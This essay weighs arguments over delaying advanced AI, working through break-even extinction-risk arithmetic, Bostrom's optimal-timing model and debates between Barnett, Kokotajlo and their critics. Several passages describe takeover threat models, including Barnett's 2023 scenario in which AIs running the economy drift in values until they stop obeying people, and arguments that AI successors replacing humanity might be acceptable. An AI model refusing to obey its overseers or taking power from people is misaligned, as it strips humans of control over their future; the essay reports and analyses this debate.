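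Companies also shape their AIs' goals. Another reader suggested that if Claude had legal rights, Anthropic could ask Claude to sign them over, and it would. Legal rights would do little to make such an AI independent, and could leave even more power with the company that trained it.

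## How much extinction risk is worth accepting for earlier benefits?

Two people could agree on how much a delay would lower the risk of human extinction and still disagree about whether to delay. People die every day of diseases that faster AI might cure, so waiting could also mean more deaths. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how many of those deaths faster AI would prevent, and on whether to count the future generations who would never exist if humanity died out.

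In his January 2026 essay, Barnett bases his moral case for speed on people alive today. He expects faster AI to bring them better medicine, much greater prosperity and a wider choice of products. He would still accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. But he would refuse a ten-year delay that cut the risk by one point, because nearly a billion people who might have lived would die in the meantime.

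### The break-even risk reduction

A simple formula shows where the line between those two cases falls. It is a deliberate simplification and doesn't come from either group. It counts only people now alive and treats every death as equally bad. On those terms, a delay is worthwhile if:

fall in extinction risk > f × D × T / N

N is the number of people alive, D is the number of deaths per year, and f is the share of those deaths that faster AI would have prevented and slower AI would not. T is the length of the delay in years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves, on average, 1% of everyone alive. Waiting leads to f × D × T deaths that faster AI would have prevented. Dividing that number by N gives a share of the population, which can be compared with the reduction in risk.

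The United Nations puts the world's population at about 8.2 billion and deaths at about 62 million a year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses nearly the same death rate, 170,000 a day. If faster AI would have prevented all of these deaths, f is 1, and the break-even risk reduction is 62 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.75 percentage points for each year of delay.

In Barnett's first case, a one-year delay that cuts extinction risk by ten percentage points is easily worth it in lives saved. The cut saves 820 million lives on average, and the delay leads to at most 62 million deaths. His second case, a ten-year delay that cuts the risk by one point, isn't worth it, because it saves 82 million lives on average and could lead to 620 million deaths.

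That 620 million is well short of his "nearly a billion". Deaths will rise as the world's population ages, but they would have to average 100 million a year to reach a billion in a decade. His figure also covers only deaths from disease and age-related decline, whereas the United Nations figure includes accidents and violence. The exaggeration doesn't change either conclusion. With a billion deaths per decade, the break-even point would be about 1.2 percentage points for one year and 12 for ten.

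Both of his cases are far from the break-even point, so most people who count only those alive today would probably agree with him. A ten-year delay that cut the risk by five points is harder to judge. It would be worthwhile if faster AI would have prevented half of the deaths in those ten years, but not if it would have prevented all of them.

### How many deaths would a delay really cause?

Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, doubts that AI would save lives so quickly. Weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic took about half a century of research. He thinks approval would take at least seven years even if AI could invent drugs instantly, so AI that was good enough in 2030 might not help patients much until the early 2040s. He adds that many people die from smoking, drinking or obesity even though they know the dangers.

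A fixed wait for approval changes when the deaths from a delay in AI happen, but not how many there are. If every cure takes ten years to reach patients, a one-year delay in AI moves the cure from year ten to year eleven, and the people who die during that extra year miss it. Deaths that AI can't prevent do lower f, and so does anything other than AI that limits the pace of medicine, such as the factories and hospitals that Barnett says it needs. If countries could build some of these while AI developed more slowly, a year's delay in AI would delay cures by less than a year. Researchers could also keep using existing AI systems if a slowdown left them on the market.

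Suppose f is 0.2, so that faster AI would prevent only a fifth of the deaths. The break-even reduction is then a fifth as large:

| Length of delay | Break-even risk reduction if f = 1 | If f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.76 points | 0.15 points |
| 2 years | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 years | 7.6 points | 1.5 points |

Barnett's second case still fails, though only narrowly. It would pass if f were below about 0.13.

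The rows for one and two years cover the delay that Amodei asked for in September. Someone who puts the extinction risk at 20% would support a two-year delay, even with f at 1, if it removed about a thirteenth of that risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could never support the same delay with f at 1, because removing the whole risk would gain only one percentage point. With f at 0.2, that person would support it if it removed just under a third of the risk. Support for a delay therefore depends heavily on both the size of the risk and a medical forecast that people in this debate rarely spell out.

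The formula also counts deaths instead of years of life. If AI cured ageing, an 80-year-old might have as much to lose as a child, so counting their deaths equally would make sense. If AI only cured particular diseases, many of the people it saved would be old and would gain fewer years. Suppose each of them gained ten years, while the average person would lose forty to extinction. Measured in years of life, the break-even reduction in extinction risk would fall to a quarter of its value, or about 0.19 percentage points for each year of delay.

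Some omissions make delay look less harmful than it is. The formula leaves out the greater wealth and better health that earlier AI would bring to people who would survive the delay anyway. It also leaves out the risk that a war or an engineered pandemic kills a large part of humanity while the world waits for AI that could have helped prevent it.

### Bostrom's model of the best time to build superintelligence

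The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make AI risk a subject of public debate, has worked out the trade-off in much more detail. His 2026 paper takes a *person-affecting* view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Refusing the surgery is also dangerous, because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something.

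Bostrom's simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live for 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below 97%.

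The 97% limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The 97% limit also doesn't mean that Bostrom thinks such a risk is acceptable, since people can choose to build superintelligence later.

His next model adds that choice. Safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. If the initial risk is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, waiting for the first year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, because Bostrom turns 40 remaining years into a yearly death rate of 1 in 40. Someone who dies while waiting loses the long life only if the AI would have been safe, which has a probability of about 80%, so the loss is also about two points.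 The gain and loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months.

The best delay in Bostrom's model varies widely with the two assumptions about risk:

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Build now | Build now | Build now | Build now |
| 1% | Build now | Build now | Build now | 14.3 years |
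| 10% | Build now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays are best only when the extinction risk starts high and research reduces it steadily but fairly slowly. Waiting is pointless if research achieves nothing, and a short delay is enough if research is very effective.

Bostrom then models people's preferences more realistically. If they care 3% less about each further year into the future, the eight-month delay grows to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries of life lose much of their value. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is to build it immediately. Adding a moderate dislike of gambling with one's life brings back a delay of about a year, after which the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone is still about 18%.

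### A short pause near the end

Safety research will probably progress faster at some stages than at others. Bostrom expects it to speed up once researchers have the system they need to make safe, because they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. Progress would slow again once they had made the easiest improvements. He therefore favours a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AI is about as capable as people across the board and then pausing before releasing it widely.

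In one of his examples, such AI is five years away. Research reduces the risk at an annual rate of 5% until then, 70% for the next three and a half months, and 25% for the year after that. If the initial risk is 20%, the best pause lasts about nine months. If people could also choose how fast to reach the pause, they would skip the five-year wait and pause for 1.3 years.

Bostrom's advice, like Plan A, includes a late pause, when AI matches the best human experts. But he would hurry to reach that point, as Mechanize's founders would. His advice depends on someone being able to stop there. If companies were racing each other, or AI improved from human level to superintelligence within weeks, there might be no time for safety research when it would be most useful.

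Bostrom thinks a leading company could pause most safely by using up its lead over competitors, since the pause would end by itself when they caught up. But he notes that current leads last only a few months. A government pause could last longer, but it might push research into military programmes or become a permanent ban. He sees a possible role for a short agreement, similar to the first pause in Plan A, in which the United States and China would stop large training runs while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

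### The death rate in Bostrom's model

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 205 million deaths among 8.2 billion people, more than three times the real number. The rate matches people's average remaining lifespan but misrepresents when they die. His model makes a 20-year-old as likely to die next year as a 90-year-old, but most people with decades to live face very little risk in the next few years. The model therefore exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

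If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, putting the real death rate of 0.76% into Bostrom's own equation lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. That is somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. A rate of 1% gives a delay of between eight and nine years. Waiting becomes worthwhile at an initial risk of about 6% with the real death rate, compared with about 19% with Bostrom's.

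The effect is smaller in Bostrom's more complicated models. If people discount the future by 3% a year and life after superintelligence is twice as good, using the real death rate changes the best choice from building immediately to waiting about two and a half years. People who accept the rest of his reasoning should still favor waiting noticeably longer than his tables imply.

### What the critics of the model say

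Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in the comments that it measures people's interests too narrowly. Kulveit pointed out that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. He expected others to quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for speed without mentioning its assumptions.

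Bostrom answered that he considers the person-affecting view one of several reasonable views that a person might weigh against each other, not the whole of ethics, and that he thinks it is useful to work out what each implies. He had also discussed people's concern for their families, which he expects roughly to cancel out, because grandparents may want a later date for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

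Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the person-affecting view itself. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for a small chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He thought existing people do care strongly about humanity's future. Another commenter disputed this, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

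Both could be partly right. A parent may spend far more on her own children than on people in 2500 and still think it would be terrible if no one were alive then.

Other readers objected that *Optimal timing for superintelligence* leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as a few people using AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Readers also pointed out that medicine might extend life without superintelligence, which would make waiting much less harmful. Bostrom calculates this effect, writing that if ageing were about to slow by 90%, a 50-year delay could do people less harm than ten years of waiting does now. But one reader complained that he never estimates how likely such an advance is. This omission matters because the size of AI's medical advantage depends on what medicine would achieve without it.

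Bostrom's results also hide a conflict of interest among people alive today. Those who are old, seriously ill or very poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so the best date for them is generally earlier than for people who are young and comfortable. According to Bostrom, giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best delay. The young would then bear more of the risk, since they have the most years to lose if the AI kills everyone.

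### Counting people who don't exist yet

The calculation comes out very differently if future people count. Bostrom himself made the best-known argument for this in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". People could one day settle other star systems and live there for billions of years. Every year of delay wastes some of that opportunity, but extinction would destroy all of it. If civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would take up only one hundred-millionth of that time, so even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would justify the wait.

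According to Barnett, Bostrom estimated that the future could contain far more than 10²³ human lives. Counting the future lives that extinction would prevent changes the break-even reduction in risk to f × D × T / (N + W), where W is the value of those lives measured in present lives. If W is 10²³, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about one part in 160 trillion.

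Barnett's ten-year case would pass at a much lower value of W. It would break even if preventing all later generations made extinction about seven and a half times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. Many people who have never thought about settling the galaxy might accept that ratio, so someone can reject Bostrom's enormous numbers and still reach the opposite conclusion from Barnett.

Even if future people count, a delay may not be worthwhile, because other dangers could wipe out humanity in the meantime. If nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove that risk, each year of delay would have to cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder (2021) used a model of this kind in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of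 a few percent from AI could be rational for humanity to accept. He added that people who mainly value their own survival should accept even more risk.

### Would AI successors preserve the future?

Barnett's main reply to "Astronomical Waste" is that AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, and could build their own civilisation and settle the cosmos in humanity's place. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave only a dead planet. He calls the AI outcome a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but it wouldn't empty the universe of intelligent life, so he thinks the 10²³ future lives shouldn't count as a reason for delay.

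If he is right, the comparison is again between present people whom AI might kill and those it might save. Barnett also argues that AI would have to be extremely capable to kill everyone, and that equally capable AI could cure ageing. Another reader replied that a cure would be harder to reach, because it requires AI to pursue one particular goal, while a powerful system with almost any large goal might destroy humanity as a side effect.

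The replacement argument holds only if AI outlives humanity. Toby Tremlett, another reader of the essay, pointed out that someone might use AI to create a deadly virus long before machines could run the world alone. If the virus killed everyone, the power stations would stop and so would the AI, and the loss would be as permanent as the one caused by Barnett's asteroid.

The argument also requires a future run by AI to be about as good as one run by people. A reader, Denkenberger, said the two would almost certainly differ in value. If the AI future were worse by one part in a billion, the loss across 10²³ lives would equal 100 trillion lives, far more than the present population.

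Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone the end of human control. It would then extend human rule only briefly by astronomical standards, rather than by billions of years. Denkenberger replied that this argument holds only if humanity is certain to lose control eventually, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping it would again be worth 100 trillion lives.

Denkenberger's arithmetic is correct, but a one-in-a-billion chance that delay makes the far future worse would count just as heavily against delay. People can't use numbers this large to decide unless they have some reason to think one of these tiny chances is bigger than the other.

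### Would their lives have value?

Bostrom has imagined an advanced civilisation in which nothing is conscious, and called it "a Disneyland without children". If AI successors weren't conscious, their civilisation could be vast and still be worth nothing. Barnett thinks people who fear this are assuming, without justification, that biological brains have a special property that computers can't reproduce.

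He developed the point in the 2024 forum thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*. He expects developers to train AI systems on human writing, so he thinks even systems with unintended goals would share many human social and moral ideas. He doubts that people would make better use of the future than these systems would, and cites factory farming as evidence of how people treat other beings. He also argued that *total utilitarianism*, which aims for the greatest sum of wellbeing, might favour faster AI, because the theory gives no special weight to humans and there could eventually be far more AIs than people.

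Kokotajlo replied that few people in effective altruism, the charitable movement they were discussing, hold such a pure form of utilitarianism. Many people would regard humanity's replacement by machines as a terrible loss, even if the machines were happy.

Dylan Richardson, another reader of the January essay, questioned Barnett's picture of AI minds. An AI might have only brief flashes of experience while it works on a task, or it might suffer. There might be many separate minds or just one. Even if Barnett is right that computers can be conscious, AI successors might not have good lives. A delay would give researchers more time to study this before anyone made the choice permanent.

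### Can anyone predict the far future?

Barnett's other reply, which doesn't depend on what AI is like, is that nobody can credibly forecast the effects of an AI policy over billions of years, since experts still disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 or 30 years. Almost nobody would support a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would bring benefits in the distant future. He thinks supporters of delay must show that it would put the world on a permanently better course and that later events wouldn't cancel its effects.

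Extinction is the hardest case for this argument. Nobody can predict a country's tax system a thousand years from now, but we can easily predict that there will be no people then if everyone dies. Guthmann gave a similar example. Five million years ago, an observer who knew that humans were coming couldn't have predicted how chimpanzees would live, but might have guessed that there would be fewer chimpanzees.

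Uncertainty also affects Barnett's side of the comparison. Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with him, suggested that the amount of change limits prediction, rather than the number of years. If economic growth became ten times as fast, people might be able to predict only a few years ahead instead of a few decades. Barnett expects AI to bring this kind of growth, and his figure of "nearly a billion" lives depends on what medicine achieves during it. Medical benefits are still easier to predict than the next billion years, but they are too uncertain to support a precise figure.

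### Disliking risk and valuing future people

Someone might refuse to risk human extinction because they dislike large risks or, separately, because they care about future generations. Both attitudes favour caution about AI.

Habryka suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Someone who cares only about the living, however cautious, might see little harm in this, because it involves no gamble and kills nobody early, but anyone who values future generations would see a catastrophe. If a disaster instead threatened to kill all but a few thousand people, who would then rebuild, someone who cares mostly about the distant future might find this far less bad than extinction. A cautious person who counts only the living would fear it almost as much as extinction.

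The break-even formula doesn't account for risk aversion. It treats a 1% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 82 million people. Bostrom does allow for risk aversion over each person's own lifespan, noting that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or end it immediately. But his main example assumes only mild caution, since people with those preferences would take the bet if their chance of winning were above about 60%. In his simplest model, which treats both lifespans as certain, that much caution lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%, though a more cautious person would set a lower limit.

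Barnett rejects a general rule that societies should slow down whenever the stakes are high. He doubts that the world would be better off if Britain had industrialised much more cautiously. He also favours a "presumption of liberty", because enforcing caution means restricting what people may do. In 2024, a reader had answered a similar argument by pointing out that people at the time couldn't have known the outcome would be good, so caution might still have been reasonable.

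Even Barnett would turn down some gambles that Bostrom's simplest model accepts. In April 2024 he wrote that he probably wouldn't cure ageing if doing so raised the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points. He may dislike risk, or he may value future people, since he said in the same post that he shared many of the intuitions behind *longtermism*, the view that effects on the distant future matter enormously. If concern for future people fully explained his answer, he would have to consider the loss of all future generations at least one and a half times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. That would lower the break-even reduction for a ten-year delay from 7.6 points to 3 or less.

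## Which of these disagreements changes the advice?

The most important disagreement is over how much a delay would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. If Barnett shared Kokotajlo's estimates of that risk, his own way of weighing lives would favour Plan A's ten-year delay. Adopting only Kokotajlo's dates wouldn't lead him to favour it. The weight people give to future generations can also change the advice, but only if delay lowers the risk at least a little.

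### Plan A by Barnett's own standard

Barnett justifies faster AI mainly by its benefits to people alive today. If only those people count, a ten-year delay such as the one the AI Futures Project proposes would have to lower extinction risk by about 7.6 percentage points to be justified. That figure assumes faster AI would have prevented every death in those ten years.

Kokotajlo's estimates in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* imply that Plan A would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 35 points, from more than 50% to about 15%. If any such catastrophe would kill everyone, this reduction would save about 2.9 billion lives on average, while the delay would lead to at most 620 million deaths. Kokotajlo's estimates therefore support the delay even if future generations are given no weight.

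Some of the catastrophes he has in mind would leave survivors, but the delay still passes if at least 22% of the catastrophes it prevents would have killed everyone (7.6 ÷ 35). If Plan A's open research and other measures could achieve half of the 35-point improvement without any delay, only the remaining 17.5 points would count in the delay's favor, and about 43% of the catastrophes it prevents would have to be ones that would have killed everyone.

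The break-even point of 7.6 points is probably too high for Plan A. In the story, AI matches the best human experts by the mid-2030s, so many patients would get better medicine before 2040. Faster AI also saves no patients in futures where it kills everyone. If that happens in half of the futures without a delay, faster AI can prevent at most half of the deaths, and the break-even point falls to 3.8.

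The delay could still be worthwhile for people alive today even if Kokotajlo's estimate of the risk is much too high. His estimates imply that Plan A removes about 70% of the risk (35 ÷ 50). If it does, the delay is worthwhile whenever the extinction risk without it is above about 11% (7.6 ÷ 0.7). Most of Hinton's 10–20% range is above that threshold.

Barnett did a similar calculation with a much lower risk. He supposed that AI had a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it, which he considered optimistic. Allowing for a rising death rate, he calculated that the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population, in exchange for a fall in risk of one percentage point. He added that even a two-year pause that halved the risk would not be worthwhile. That case is closer, because a two-year pause would need to lower the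 risk by only 1.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. Halving the risk would be enough if faster AI prevented fewer than about two-thirds of deaths.

### Swapping one belief at a time

Each row below starts from Kokotajlo's estimates or Barnett's 2% example and changes one belief. The numbers are illustrative calculations, in percentage points, and neither group has published them. Unless noted otherwise, each row counts only people alive today, treats every catastrophe as fatal to everyone, and assumes that faster AI would prevent all deaths.

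| Starting point | Belief changed | Fall in extinction risk (calculated or assumed) | Fall needed (calculated) | Is a ten-year delay worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Future people don't count | 35 | 7.6 | Yes |
| Kokotajlo | Only a fifth of catastrophes kill everyone | 7 | 7.6 | Narrowly no |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion has a 20% chance, as Erdil thinks, instead of 50% | 14 | 7.6 | Yes |
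| Kokotajlo | Delay barely lowers the risk, as Barnett thinks | 0.1 | 7.6 | No |
| Barnett's example | None | 1 | 7.6 | No |
| Barnett's example | AI arrives as early as Kokotajlo expects | 1 | 7.6 | No |
| Barnett's example | Delay removes the whole risk | 2 | 7.6 | No |
| Barnett's example | The risk is 50%, and delay still halves it | 25 | 7.6 | Yes |
| Barnett's example | Faster AI prevents only a fifth of deaths | 1 | 1.5 | No |
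| Barnett's example | Extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive | 1 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Barnett's example | A peaceful loss of control is half as bad as everyone dying, and delay makes it 20 points less likely | Equivalent to 11 | 7.6 | Yes |

The size of the risk matters so much because it limits how much risk a delay can remove. If the risk is 2%, even a delay that made AI perfectly safe would meet Barnett's standard only if faster AI would prevent at most about a quarter of deaths.

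Dates affect the advice indirectly. They aren't in the formula, but people may have less time to correct mistakes if AI research is automated soon and progress then speeds up. Someone who expects alignment to be easy could accept Kokotajlo's dates and still see little reason to wait.

The chance of an intelligence explosion affects the advice more directly. If delay helps only in futures with an explosion, lowering the chance of one from 50% to 20% lowers the benefit in proportion, from 35 points to 14. That is still enough, so Erdil's odds would support Plan A if he also shared Kokotajlo's view of how an explosion would end.

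Suppose instead that Barnett accepted a 50% risk but thought delay couldn't lower it. The formula would rule out any delay, because it counts only deaths and delay would prevent none. But in the half of cases where AI kills everyone, a one-year delay gives each person an extra year of life. In the other half, about 0.76% of people die during the delay, before the cures arrive. Measured in years of life, the delay is worthwhile unless each of those people would otherwise have gained more than about 130 years (1 ÷ 0.0076). Barnett agrees that it would be good to postpone a danger with no benefits, such as an asteroid, but he expects AI to greatly extend people's lives. He could therefore accept a high risk and still reasonably oppose a delay that did nothing to reduce it.

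How much weight future people get can change the advice when delay reduces extinction risk only slightly. If extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, Barnett's fall of one percentage point is enough to justify delay. If the fall is only a tenth of a point, extinction has to be about 76 times as bad. If delay doesn't reduce the risk at all, valuing future people more doesn't help justify it. Barnett would also reject treating extinction as worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because he expects AI successors to continue civilisation.

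The argument about peaceful disempowerment can favour delay even if AI never kills anyone. Plan A still ends with people handing power to AIs, so it helps only if a later, better-prepared transfer would be a much smaller loss than an early one. Someone who objects to any transfer would want a permanent halt instead.

A critic told Barnett that a well-timed slowdown of five years or less could halve the risk. Barnett replied that he doubted even a long delay would lower it by more than a tiny amount, and that this factual question was probably the core of their disagreement. The critic thought ordinary moral views would favour a year's delay if it lowered the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, while Barnett thought the figure was closer to one point. A ten-year delay would therefore have to lower the risk by one point to meet the critic's standard and ten points to meet Barnett's. Kokotajlo's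 35 points would meet both standards, and a tenth of a point would meet neither.

### People who mix the positions

Forecast dates do not determine the advice. In 2025, Barnett and Erdil differed by about twenty years on when economic growth would exceed 5%, yet they founded Mechanize together that year. Erdil's forecasts have since moved much closer to Kokotajlo's, but he still works on AI at Google DeepMind.

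The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change than either group. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI's economic effects will probably take decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They recommend resilience, which means getting better at limiting and recovering from harm, and they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations. Slow change gives people more time to learn from mistakes, which makes a deliberate delay less useful. Their advice also differs from Mechanize's, since someone who expects slow change may have no particular wish to speed it up.

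Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt, and their argument doesn't depend on a particular date for superintelligence. They think disaster is nearly certain, and at a 99% risk even Bostrom's simplest model favours not building superintelligence. The scenario authors are less pessimistic about what people could learn in ten years, and they doubt that a complete halt would last. People who agree that the present path is very dangerous could still disagree about whether to choose Plan A or a halt because of those two beliefs.

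Davidson, writing for Forethought, shares much of the scenario authors' concern but does not want to build as many data centres during a slowdown as they do. Agreeing about the danger can therefore lead people to support a slowdown while they still disagree about which kind is safest.

Someone can oppose a pause without supporting acceleration. One safety researcher told Barnett that a small fall in risk didn't justify a large pause, and worried that a pause by only some companies would penalise the more cautious ones. But he saw no such problem with declining to speed AI up, and guessed that Mechanize did more harm than good.

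The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, takes another intermediate position. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but aren't sure how much this will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be. They also worry that governments would carry out a slowdown badly. They want the United States to prepare now and set risk thresholds in advance. If AI research crossed a threshold, companies would move resources from the most dangerous work to safety and to wider use of existing AI.

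### Has Barnett changed his mind?

In 2023 Barnett described how he thought AI was most likely to go wrong. AI and robots would go from producing about 10% of economic output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People would retire and hand over real power while keeping their official titles. The AIs would be content to work for people at first, but their values would slowly drift until they stopped obeying, and humanity would lose control or die out.

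Barnett called this scenario somewhat likely and very bad, and wasn't sure what to do about it. He put the chance below 50% mainly because he hoped people could use AI to see the danger coming and avoid it, since the scenario involved no great deception.

A critic later contrasted this with the founders' claim that full automation is inevitable and desirable, and suspected that clever people were finding reasons to see themselves as heroes. Barnett answered that his views had changed, but less than the critic thought. He still considers the 2023 story his best guess at how things could go wrong. He said it was a poor choice of words to use "disempowerment" for both violent seizures of power and peaceful transfers. He objects mainly to the violent kind, which he now considers unlikely.

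This explains part of the difference. People in the 2023 story hand over power voluntarily, as in the peaceful transfer that Barnett now defends. But the story ends with AIs refusing to obey and perhaps with human extinction, so the new distinction can't make the whole story benign. He also seems to have lowered his estimate of the probability, from "somewhat likely" to "unlikely", although the 2023 estimate covered more than violent outcomes.

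His present doubts about delay fit the old story. If AIs' values drift only after they have been running the economy for years, a few more years of laboratory research beforehand might not prevent the drift. Researchers would need to understand how AI societies change over time, which they might learn only by watching them. The scenario authors worry more about misalignment that arises during training, and extra time has a clearer use in preventing that.

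### Do financial interests explain the split?

Mechanize's founders have gained from the race to automate work, and AI companies would probably buy fewer of the company's training environments if governments stopped training runs. Plan A would also slow Google DeepMind, where Besiroglu and Erdil now work.

The timing counts against the idea that Mechanize produced its founders' opinions. Barnett had warned about an indefinite pause before the company existed, and in 2024 he was already arguing that faster AI might be morally good. Another forum user defended the founders on these grounds. It is at least as plausible that the founders started an automation company because they already favoured automation.

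Even if money didn't create their original views, it could have influenced them afterwards. Founders who have raised millions of dollars and hired dozens of people would find it hard to announce that their work was too dangerous to continue, and that might affect which objections they take seriously. Their essay on inevitability, for example, leaves out misalignment, although they discussed it at length elsewhere a month or so later. Erdil's recent agreement with Kokotajlo suggests that his job hasn't stopped him from changing his mind.

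The AI Futures Project faces different pressures. Many of its donors presumably worry about AI, and it might lose donors, readers and political influence if it concluded that the danger was small. Frightening scenarios also attract attention, and Kokotajlo's reputation now rests largely on one. But the team has moved its forecasts later when it thought the evidence required it, even when this made the title *AI 2027* awkward.

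According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo risked millions of dollars in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but neither sincerity nor a financial stake determines whether someone is right about alignment.

Someone's motives matter more when readers have to rely on their judgement than when readers can check the reasoning. Readers can check whether a ten-year delay needs a 7.6-point fall in risk, but they can't do the same for Barnett's belief that the risk is very low, or for Kokotajlo's belief that Plan A would reduce it to 15%. They should be more cautious about those two estimates and compare them with estimates from people who have less to gain.

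### What could both groups accept?

Some measures make sense on either group's premises because they have few downsides if an intelligence explosion never comes. Fist and colleagues looked for policies that target only serious and irreversible harms, don't slow the spread of existing AI, and don't create a regulator that a few companies could capture. The founders haven't endorsed the list, but several items on it are compatible with rapid automation.

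Reporting is the easiest of these because none of the measures proposed for it would require a company to stop training. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill before the US Congress since June 2026, would require companies to report an internal model that has shown, without prompting, that it can materially speed up AI research. That would help fill the gap on automated research in the California and New York laws. Another bill would protect employees who report dangers. Kokotajlo also wants stronger whistleblower protection and for companies to publish the rules and values they train their models to follow.

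The groups would probably disagree about how much else to publish. Fist and colleagues want companies to share more of the science behind AI progress voluntarily, but oppose a legal requirement. Besiroglu wants to see companies' experiments with different amounts of staff and computing power, which would be consistent with voluntary sharing. Plan A would make nearly all frontier research public.

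Both groups could also support a more capable government. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced AI, at least $84 million a year and a direct line to senior officials. If the founders are right about the risk, competent officials are less likely to overreact to a minor incident. If the scenario is right, those officials may notice an intelligence explosion in time to act.

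Research on verification is harder for the founders to accept, because it would make a slowdown easier to enforce. Engineers are trying to let rival countries check how data centres use their chips without seeing private data, but Fist and colleagues estimate that barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem. Opponents of a slowdown still have a reason to support this research. If a frightening incident forced governments to act before the technology was ready, they might have to shut down whole data centres because they couldn't restrict only the dangerous work. Better verification could also reduce the intrusive surveillance that Barnett fears.

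Some of the list is disputed. It includes extending America's lead over China, whereas Plan A would let China catch up in exchange for a deal. Kokotajlo's proposed limit on computing power for research and training would also be disputed, because its purpose is to slow progress.

The groups could agree more easily about which jobs AI should learn next. Kokotajlo said it would be much better if AI companies automated other jobs first and "saved their own job for last". Mechanize's founders think most of AI's value lies in ordinary work, so they could pursue much of their goal by building training environments for bookkeeping or logistics. But they started with software engineering, which is far more useful for automating AI research.
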